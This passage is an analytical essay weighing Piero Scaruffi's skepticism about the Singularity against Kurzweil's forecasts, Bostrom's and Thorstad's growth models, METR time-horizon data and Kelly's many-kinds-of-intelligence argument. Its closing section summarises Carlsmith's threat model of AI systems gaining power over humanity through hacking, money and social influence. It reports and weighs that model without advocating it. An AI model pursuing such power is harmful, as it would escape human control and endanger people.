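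AI did not have to wait for neuroscience. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* divides Allen's argument into three ways of getting the software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Today's language models were built the third way. The complexity brake may well have slowed brain science, but it did not hold back the engineers behind these models, and they did not need Kurzweil's plan to copy the brain's design.

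### Brute-force A.I. and the supply of computing power

Scaruffi uses the term "brute-force A.I." for AI that advances through more computing power and data rather than new ideas. His main example in the 2016 book is a 2012 Google experiment in which 16,000 processors learned to recognise cats from millions of YouTube videos. He estimates that AlphaGo, Google's go program, drew 440,000 watts, while its human opponent's brain used 20. He wonders whether the slow computers of the 1960s helped the field by forcing researchers to be inventive.

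From this, Scaruffi (2018) predicts in *Recap* that brute-force AI is unlikely to succeed at anything except pattern recognition, and that the end of Moore's law will force researchers to find cleverer methods. The first prediction has failed, unless one counts writing software and proving theorems as pattern recognition. The second assumes that progress in AI depends on progress in chips.

Chips are still improving, but more slowly. In 2016 Scaruffi reported that Intel had announced it would not go beyond its 7-nanometre generation. By late 2025 Intel was making chips it calls 18A, for 18 ångströms (1.8 nanometres), and its Taiwanese rival TSMC had started production at 2 nanometres. These labels no longer measure any part of the chip, so transistor counts are a better guide. The number of transistors Nvidia puts on each piece of silicon has grown fifteenfold since 2012, doubling about every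 three years, compared with every two under Moore's law. Kurzweil's 2019 date for the end of Moore's law was therefore too early, and the doubling time for transistors has not kept shrinking as he expected.

Growth in price-performance has slowed as well. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips rises by about 30% a year. It therefore doubles every 2.6 years, about twice the sixteen months in Kurzweil's 2024 book. At that rate, the thirty doublings in his original derivation of 2045 would take almost eighty years.

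Yet Epoch AI also found that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of this growth. Most of it came from companies buying more chips and running them for longer, and no company can triple its spending every year for long. Scaruffi was right that brute-force A.I. depends on finite resources, but the scarce ones are now money and electricity more than smaller transistors.

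### A difficulty for Scaruffi

Scaruffi criticized the neural networks of 2013 as old ideas run on faster computers. But if old ideas and more computing power were enough to produce the systems that followed, then faster hardware did lead to more capable machines, which is the argument he rejected.

He could answer that the later success needed new ideas, and to some extent it did. The transformer, introduced in 2017, lets a network weigh every word in a passage against the others and processes the words in parallel during training. Researchers then learned to train models on people's judgements of their answers, and later to reward them for working through long problems correctly. New methods can also reduce the hardware needed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned go only by playing against itself, ran on a single machine with four specialised chips and won 100 games out of 100 against the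 version that had beaten Lee Sedol.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues tried to separate the effects of better methods and more computing power. They estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, but they attributed 60% to 95% of the recent improvement to growth in computing power. Much of the transformer's value comes from how well it uses large numbers of chips.

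New methods therefore weaken the objection to Scaruffi but don't remove it. They also create another problem for him, because he had said a conceptual breakthrough would change his mind. Either the transformer counts as one and his condition has been met, or brute force has achieved far more than he thought possible.

### A doubling every 3.6 months

Scaruffi likes to ask believers what machines can do today that they could not do five years ago. He says the answers in the 2010s were minor refinements or false. Believers can now answer him with a measure of performance instead of transistors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long skilled people need for the same work. A horizon of eight hours does not mean that the model runs for eight hours, or that it can be trusted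 with a day's work.

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. Scaruffi said this kind of evidence was missing, and his remark about wallets does not apply to it.

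The number of radio stations in Scaruffi's example doubled every 3.6 months, as AI time horizons have, but stopped doubling almost as soon as his figures end. If time horizons kept up their pace for another two years, they would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to some 2,700, which is more than a year of full-time work. The doubling time alone cannot show whether this will happen. A forecaster would also need to know what limits the growth, as the radio band limited the number of stations. Candidates include money, electricity, and the supply of tasks that a computer can mark. Tasks with checkable answers also don't represent all work.

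### Kurzweil's forecasting record

Scaruffi also distrusts the extrapolation because of Kurzweil's record of predictions. In a 2016 passage in *Intermezzo*, Scaruffi (2018) says he could not find "a single prediction by Kurzweil that turned out to be true", except for those that everybody was already making. He adds that an anonymous Wikipedia article nevertheless credited Kurzweil with a success rate of 86%.

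The 86% is Kurzweil's own figure. In a report of October 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009, most of them from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), and marked 115 as entirely correct and 12 as essentially correct. Earlier that year he had counted 108 predictions in the book and credited himself with 102, or 94%. The score depends so much on how he divides his own sentences into predictions that it is weak evidence of his accuracy.

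In *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), the science journalist John Rennie found that Kurzweil's most clearly successful predictions were often unoriginal. Kurzweil gets credit for foreseeing in 1990 that ordinary people would use computer networks every day, but the French had been buying train tickets and sending messages on the Minitel network since the 1980s. Other predictions were so loosely worded that they could hardly fail. Kurzweil had said that by 2009 people speaking different languages would commonly use translation software on the telephone, and he defended this by pointing to some apps that appeared at the end of that year.

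Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University, asked volunteers to judge the predictions in the 1999 book. In 2013 they rated fewer than half of the predictions for 2009 as true or mostly true. When he repeated this in 2020 with the predictions for 2019, the share was about a quarter. These results are far below Kurzweil's own score, but they contradict Scaruffi's "not one" unless nearly all the successes were obvious beforehand. Scaruffi's exception for obvious predictions makes his claim hard to test, because almost any correct prediction looks obvious afterwards.

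Kurzweil's missed predictions often come true later than he expected. Driverless taxis and live speech translation are in everyday use now, a decade or more after the dates he gave. This is a serious fault in a forecaster who names exact years, though a much smaller one than predicting things that never happen. His most distinctive prediction, human-level AI by 2029, cannot be judged yet. In 2010, Rennie reported the objection of neuroscientists and AI researchers that nobody had "more than the faintest idea" of how to do it, but few AI researchers would say that today.

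## The argument against imminent superhuman intelligence

Even if computing power kept growing as Kurzweil expects, the Singularity would still need machines that can outthink people. Scaruffi doubts that anyone has said clearly what such a machine would do.

### What counts as superhuman

In *Non-human Intelligence is Already Here*, Scaruffi (2018) lists abilities that people lack. Bats catch insects in total darkness, purple martins migrate between Brazil and the United States without maps, and ant colonies manage their foragers by a method that engineers later reinvented for the Internet. In the 1940s, machines already calculated the paths of shells faster than any human brain could. Scaruffi thinks only habit keeps people from calling these abilities superhuman, and he asks whether a skill will count as superhuman just because a machine has it instead of an animal. Since the 1950s, computers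 have done calculations that no expert could check in a reasonable time, so he concludes that either the Singularity happened then or nobody has said which task would mark its arrival.

This is a fair complaint about loose talk, but in 1965 I. J. Good defined such a machine as one that greatly outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Bats, clocks and calculators don't meet this definition because each is good at only a few things.

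In his 2013 essay Scaruffi asked what a superhuman intelligence could do that he could not. If the answer is that people cannot conceive of it, he wrote, then we are back to believing in angels and miracles. That is a good reply to anyone who gives this answer, but other answers are possible. In the 2016 edition Scaruffi himself imagines a machine that reads everything ever digitised in a few seconds and copies whatever another machine has learned. People can also predict a result without knowing how it will come about, as when a beginner expects to lose to a chess grandmaster without foreseeing the moves.

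Scaruffi takes another argument from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything governed by universal laws. Since machines obey such laws, Scaruffi infers that a machine too intelligent for people to understand would have to break the laws of nature, and so would not be a machine. He also tends to agree with the philosopher Colin McGinn that every kind of brain, including ours, has limits on what it can grasp, but he never quite reconciles this view with Deutsch's.

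Deutsch's claim is about what people could eventually explain. Given enough time, they might understand every move of a modern chess program, but they lose the game before they can work those moves out. A Singularity requires only machines that work things out much sooner than people do, and no law of nature forbids that.

In 2016 Scaruffi added that it sounds like "a bit of an oxymoron" for a lower intelligence to build the highest one on purpose, though it could do so by luck. Modern AI depends more on luck than he assumed. Engineers choose a network's design and data, but not the billions of numbers that training sets. In his lecture slides *Generative A.I. in Context* (Scaruffi, 2023), he wrote of models like the one behind ChatGPT, "Nobody knows why it works so well".

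Scaruffi tentatively concluded in 2016 that machines could be as intelligent as people but not more so, though he admitted that this depended on a very vague definition of intelligence. Yet in *P.S. What i did not Say*, Scaruffi (2018) denies having ruled out superhuman intelligence. The two statements are consistent only if "superhuman" in 2018 refers to abilities such as a bat's hearing, rather than to the machines cleverer than people that he rejected in 2016.

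### The theorems of Church and Turing

The 2013 essay also contains a mathematical argument. Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can tell, for every statement in first-order logic, whether it is valid. Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop.

Turing's result has a short proof. Suppose a program *H* could always correctly determine whether a program would stop on a given input. A programmer could then write a program *D* that takes any program's text and uses *H* to check whether that program would stop when given its own text. *D* then runs forever if *H* outputs yes and stops if *H* outputs no. When *D* is given its own text, either output from *H* is wrong, so *H* cannot exist.

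These theorems rule out a method that works in every case, and nobody has shown that people have one either. They therefore do not show what Scaruffi claimed, that people can understand something machines cannot. A program that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it won't. The theorems also do not prevent a computer from proving them. In 1984 Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore published a proof of Turing's result that their program had checked. AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

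By 2016 Scaruffi had retreated from the argument. He attributed it to other critics and remarked that nobody, to his knowledge, had spelled out what computers will never do better than people. He even suspected that "another kind of 'religion'" makes people reluctant to accept machines as their equals.

### Steam engines that helped make steam engines

Scaruffi is not impressed by the self-improvement loop, and replies that a similar loop has existed since about 1776. James Watt's steam engines helped the ironmaster John Wilkinson make metal, which went into better steam engines. (Scaruffi says steel, but Watt's cylinders were cast iron.) The loop accelerated for a while in the nineteenth century. Then the electric motor replaced the steam engine and started its own loop, and people designed every improvement in both.

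The example shows that machines can help make better machines for a century without any explosion. But it leaves out the step that matters most to Good and Kurzweil, in which a machine does the designing, so a better machine is also a better designer. A better steam engine produced more iron, but it did not make Watt a better designer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put this into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equals the design effort divided by the difficulty of further improvement. With human designers, effort depends on how many people work on the problem. If the machine does the work, effort rises with its intelligence, *I*. Everything then depends on how the difficulty changes. If effort equals *I*, in suitable units, the possibilities include these:

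| Difficulty of the next improvement | Growth rate of *I* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/*I* | *I*² | Infinite intelligence in a finite time |
| Stays the same | *I* | Exponential growth |
| Rises in proportion to *I* | Constant | Steady growth, with no explosion |
| Rises as *I*² | 1/*I* | Ever slower growth |

Replacing the human designer therefore makes an explosion possible but does not guarantee one. Bostrom considered a case in which the difficulty of further improvement falls, and supported it with Moore's law, supposing that computers had doubled in capacity every 18 months with roughly constant effort. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this history in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He points out that keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so the difficulty had been rising.

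### Why the loop might slow down

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence, but he denies that their intelligence would then grow explosively. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so progress becomes harder. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. He thinks machines doing research would face the same decline, because the remaining problems would be harder no matter who worked on them.

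Bottlenecks could also slow the loop. If nine-tenths of a process can run arbitrarily fast and the rest cannot change, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. For example, an AI that could design a chip in a minute would still have to wait for someone to build the factory.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model in *The Singularity is not coming* (2012). He gave an imaginary science 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrived one after another, each with the same total effort to spend, and chose the most valuable discoveries they could make with it. On average, the first researcher contributed 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. He then imagined an AI that researches AI and uses every discovery to work faster. Because each discovery is worth less than the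 one before, the AI's progress eventually falls towards zero, although it can look exponential at first.

Chollet's assumptions guarantee that the AI will stagnate. If each discovery is worth 90% of the previous one, all of them together are worth only ten times the first, however fast the AI works. But the assumptions don't determine the level at which it stagnates, which could be just above human ability or far beyond it. Chollet offered the model without data and told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog".

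Thorstad's argument is stronger because he has historical evidence, but that evidence also raises a problem for him. Moore's law held for decades even though research became harder, because companies kept hiring more researchers. People take decades to train, but a company could copy an AI that does research as soon as it had a chip to run it on. The number of chips would then limit progress, though there might still be a burst of very fast progress before it slowed.

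Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, citing chess Elo ratings as one example. But the Elo scale is logarithmic: every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites believers to supply a measure of intelligence that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizons are now a candidate, though they measure the length of tasks, not intelligence.

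### 200,000 years, or never

In *The Timeframe of Artificial General Intelligence*, a chapter from the 2016 book, Scaruffi (2018) uses a definition of AGI from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in which the necessary abilities include scientific creativity, common sense and social skills. He estimates that AGI will take "roughly 200,000 years", the time he thinks evolution needs to produce a new species at least as intelligent as ours. He answers "Never" to the question of when a machine will hold a conversation like his with the reader, if engineers proceed by small steps from existing machines.

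The pace of evolution is a questionable guide to the pace of engineering. Birds took tens of millions of years to evolve, but nobody would have used that figure to predict when people would build an aeroplane. Scaruffi himself insists that machines do not evolve, because people improve them.

Scaruffi openly says he arrived at "Never" by "simply projecting the progress" he had witnessed, which was very little and very slow. This is extrapolation, the method he criticises in Kurzweil, but with a slower rate of progress. Within seven years of the 2016 edition, he was lecturing on ChatGPT. His extrapolation failed because a past rate of change does not have to continue, a point he makes himself when he discusses radio stations and cars.

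### His markers in late 2026

Scaruffi complained in 2013 that Singularity enthusiasts had published no list of predictions that anyone could check. His own writing contains several.

Scaruffi (2018), in *A Failed Experiment*, lists conversation, translation and software that writes software among AI's unfulfilled ideas, but all three now exist. In 2013 he said that online translators could handle only the simplest sentences, as in the 1970s. By 2023 he expected them to make every scholarly article ever published readable in any language. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out long programming tasks on their own, now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

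Scaruffi wrote that no machine was remotely close to repairing a washing machine, "let alone a software bug". He had the order wrong, because AI agents now fix software bugs every day and washing machines still need a technician. In 2013 he also guessed that machines might be able to read a novel 50 or 100 years later, and thought they were very far from producing even an abstract summary of one. Language models could produce such summaries within about ten years. He also raised the separate question of whether a machine can understand a novel as a person does.

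Scaruffi's claims about driving are mostly out of date. In 2013 he wrote that no car had driven "even one meter without help from humans". Waymo, a sister company of Google, now carries paying passengers in several American cities with nobody at the wheel. Its cars stop for pedestrians and cross junctions that have no traffic lights. They still rely on detailed maps and on remote staff for guidance in unclear situations. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars stopped and blocked the road while human drivers kept driving.

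Scaruffi's favourite question was when a machine would be able to cross a street that has no traffic light. In 2016 he thought it would probably take several decades. A reader of his 2013 essay had joked that a robot that looked like a runaway baby carriage would do well, because drivers would brake for it. Starship Technologies' delivery robots, which look like picnic coolers on wheels, now cross ordinary streets. Walking through chaotic traffic, where pedestrians and drivers exchange glances to work out who goes first, is a much harder test.

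No robot has yet passed what Scaruffi calls the "Scaruffi Test", which compares how well a robot and a person dribble a football. Scaruffi says he will be impressed when a robot beats Lionel Messi, and he called the year 3450 a realistic date for an android that plays decent football. In June 2025, teams of humanoid robots played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control. Several fell over, and helpers carried two off on stretchers. The robots were nowhere near Messi's level, but 3450 already looks too late a date for decent football.

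Scaruffi chose this test because he thinks the body defines a human being. It is a poor test of intelligence, since Stephen Hawking would have failed it. But it is relevant to the self-improvement loop, because machines with clumsy hands still need people to build factories and run experiments.

### After ChatGPT

Scaruffi's 2023 slides are his fullest response to language models, and they show a change of mind. In 2013 he had called progress in language since 1970 insignificant. Now he writes that "This method works", unlike the AI of his own generation. He says ChatGPT writes better than most people, though its poetry is really bad. He compares the transformer to John von Neumann's 1945 design for the general-purpose computer and asks whether it is a new computer architecture. That comes close to the conceptual breakthrough he had demanded. But he attributes what is different about the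 new models to bigger data and faster computation, which sounds like brute-force A.I. again.

He also identifies an exponential trend of his own, calculating that the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) had been doubling every four to six months. He writes that Moore's law led to AI and leaves open where this new law will lead.

Scaruffi had not accepted superhuman intelligence. He argues that because these systems learn from people, they inherit human weaknesses and are "(at best) equal to us". That argument was plausible for a chatbot that imitated Internet text, but AlphaGo Zero had already surpassed every human player without studying human games. Later language models learned from problems with checkable answers as well as from human writing, and in parts of mathematics they now go beyond what people had managed.

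His view of robots had changed less. He writes that "the body is the really difficult problem" because engineers have cloned the human mind but not the human body. The markers support him on this point, since the things that looked difficult turned out to be easier than those that looked easy.

### Many kinds of intelligence

Such uneven results fit an argument that Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made in 2017. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so humans and machines cannot be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel remembers where it put thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats everyone at arithmetic. Kelly therefore considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He expects a variety of alien minds, each good at different things. Like Scaruffi, he compares the belief in a superhuman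 takeover to religion.

Kelly asked Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that AI advances by levels, and each new level requires exponential improvement in computing and algorithms. Kelly took this as almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion, and it supports Thorstad's point that large increases in computing produce modest gains. Kurzweil thought only a few levels remained before machines matched the human neocortex, so he kept his date of 2029.

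Kelly adds that thinking alone cannot cure cancer, because researchers also need experiments on living bodies, and those take time. This is a version of Thorstad's bottleneck. It is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence would solve everything overnight, but it applies less to mathematics and programming, where a computer can test an idea immediately.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, defend a similar view, expecting AI to combine superhuman abilities in some fields with subhuman ones in others. But even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can surpass another in nearly all of them, as most adults surpass most toddlers. Kelly answers that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be best at everything. A blog post, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, replies that the trade-offs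 constraining evolved brains need not limit machines. A brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a data centre can add another building. Kelly's own list of possible minds includes one that can create a greater mind, which creates a greater one still.

### Where Scaruffi sees danger

Scaruffi worries more about people becoming stupid than about machines becoming clever. He writes that a machine can pass the Turing test either because it has become as intelligent as a person or because people have become as stupid as a machine. Someone who always follows a phone's directions stops forming mental maps. Scaruffi blames rules and regulations even more than devices for this decline. Once a company reduces a job to a script, the worker no longer needs judgement, and a machine can easily take over.

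There is some evidence for this. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths about 28% of the time before they began using it and 22% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed. It also concerns only one skill, and Scaruffi grants that new tools bring new skills.

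Scaruffi also fears that a heavily automated world could become too complicated to manage. He says this has nothing to do with how intelligent the machines are, since cities, armies and sewers have always been hard to run. In 2023 he added disinformation to his concerns, writing that language models can be dangerous "precisely because they are not intelligent" and because intelligent people can manipulate them.

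Scaruffi says he would not panic if machines did outthink us, because bacteria survived the arrival of animals and still outnumber every other form of life on Earth. The comparison is less comforting than he intends, since he notes in the same passage that we kill bacteria when they harm us. Many larger species have fared much worse at human hands.

His conceptual case also does not address the arguments about risk that do not depend on a Singularity. Thorstad describes one by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which AI systems threaten humanity through ordinary powers such as hacking, money and social influence. Such systems would not have to be incomprehensible or good at physical skills such as football. Thorstad thinks Carlsmith has not shown that these powers could destroy humanity or permanently disempower it, and he argues that slower progress would give people more time to respond.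 But responding would require people who can still tell when a machine is wrong, and Scaruffi expects automation to leave fewer of them.
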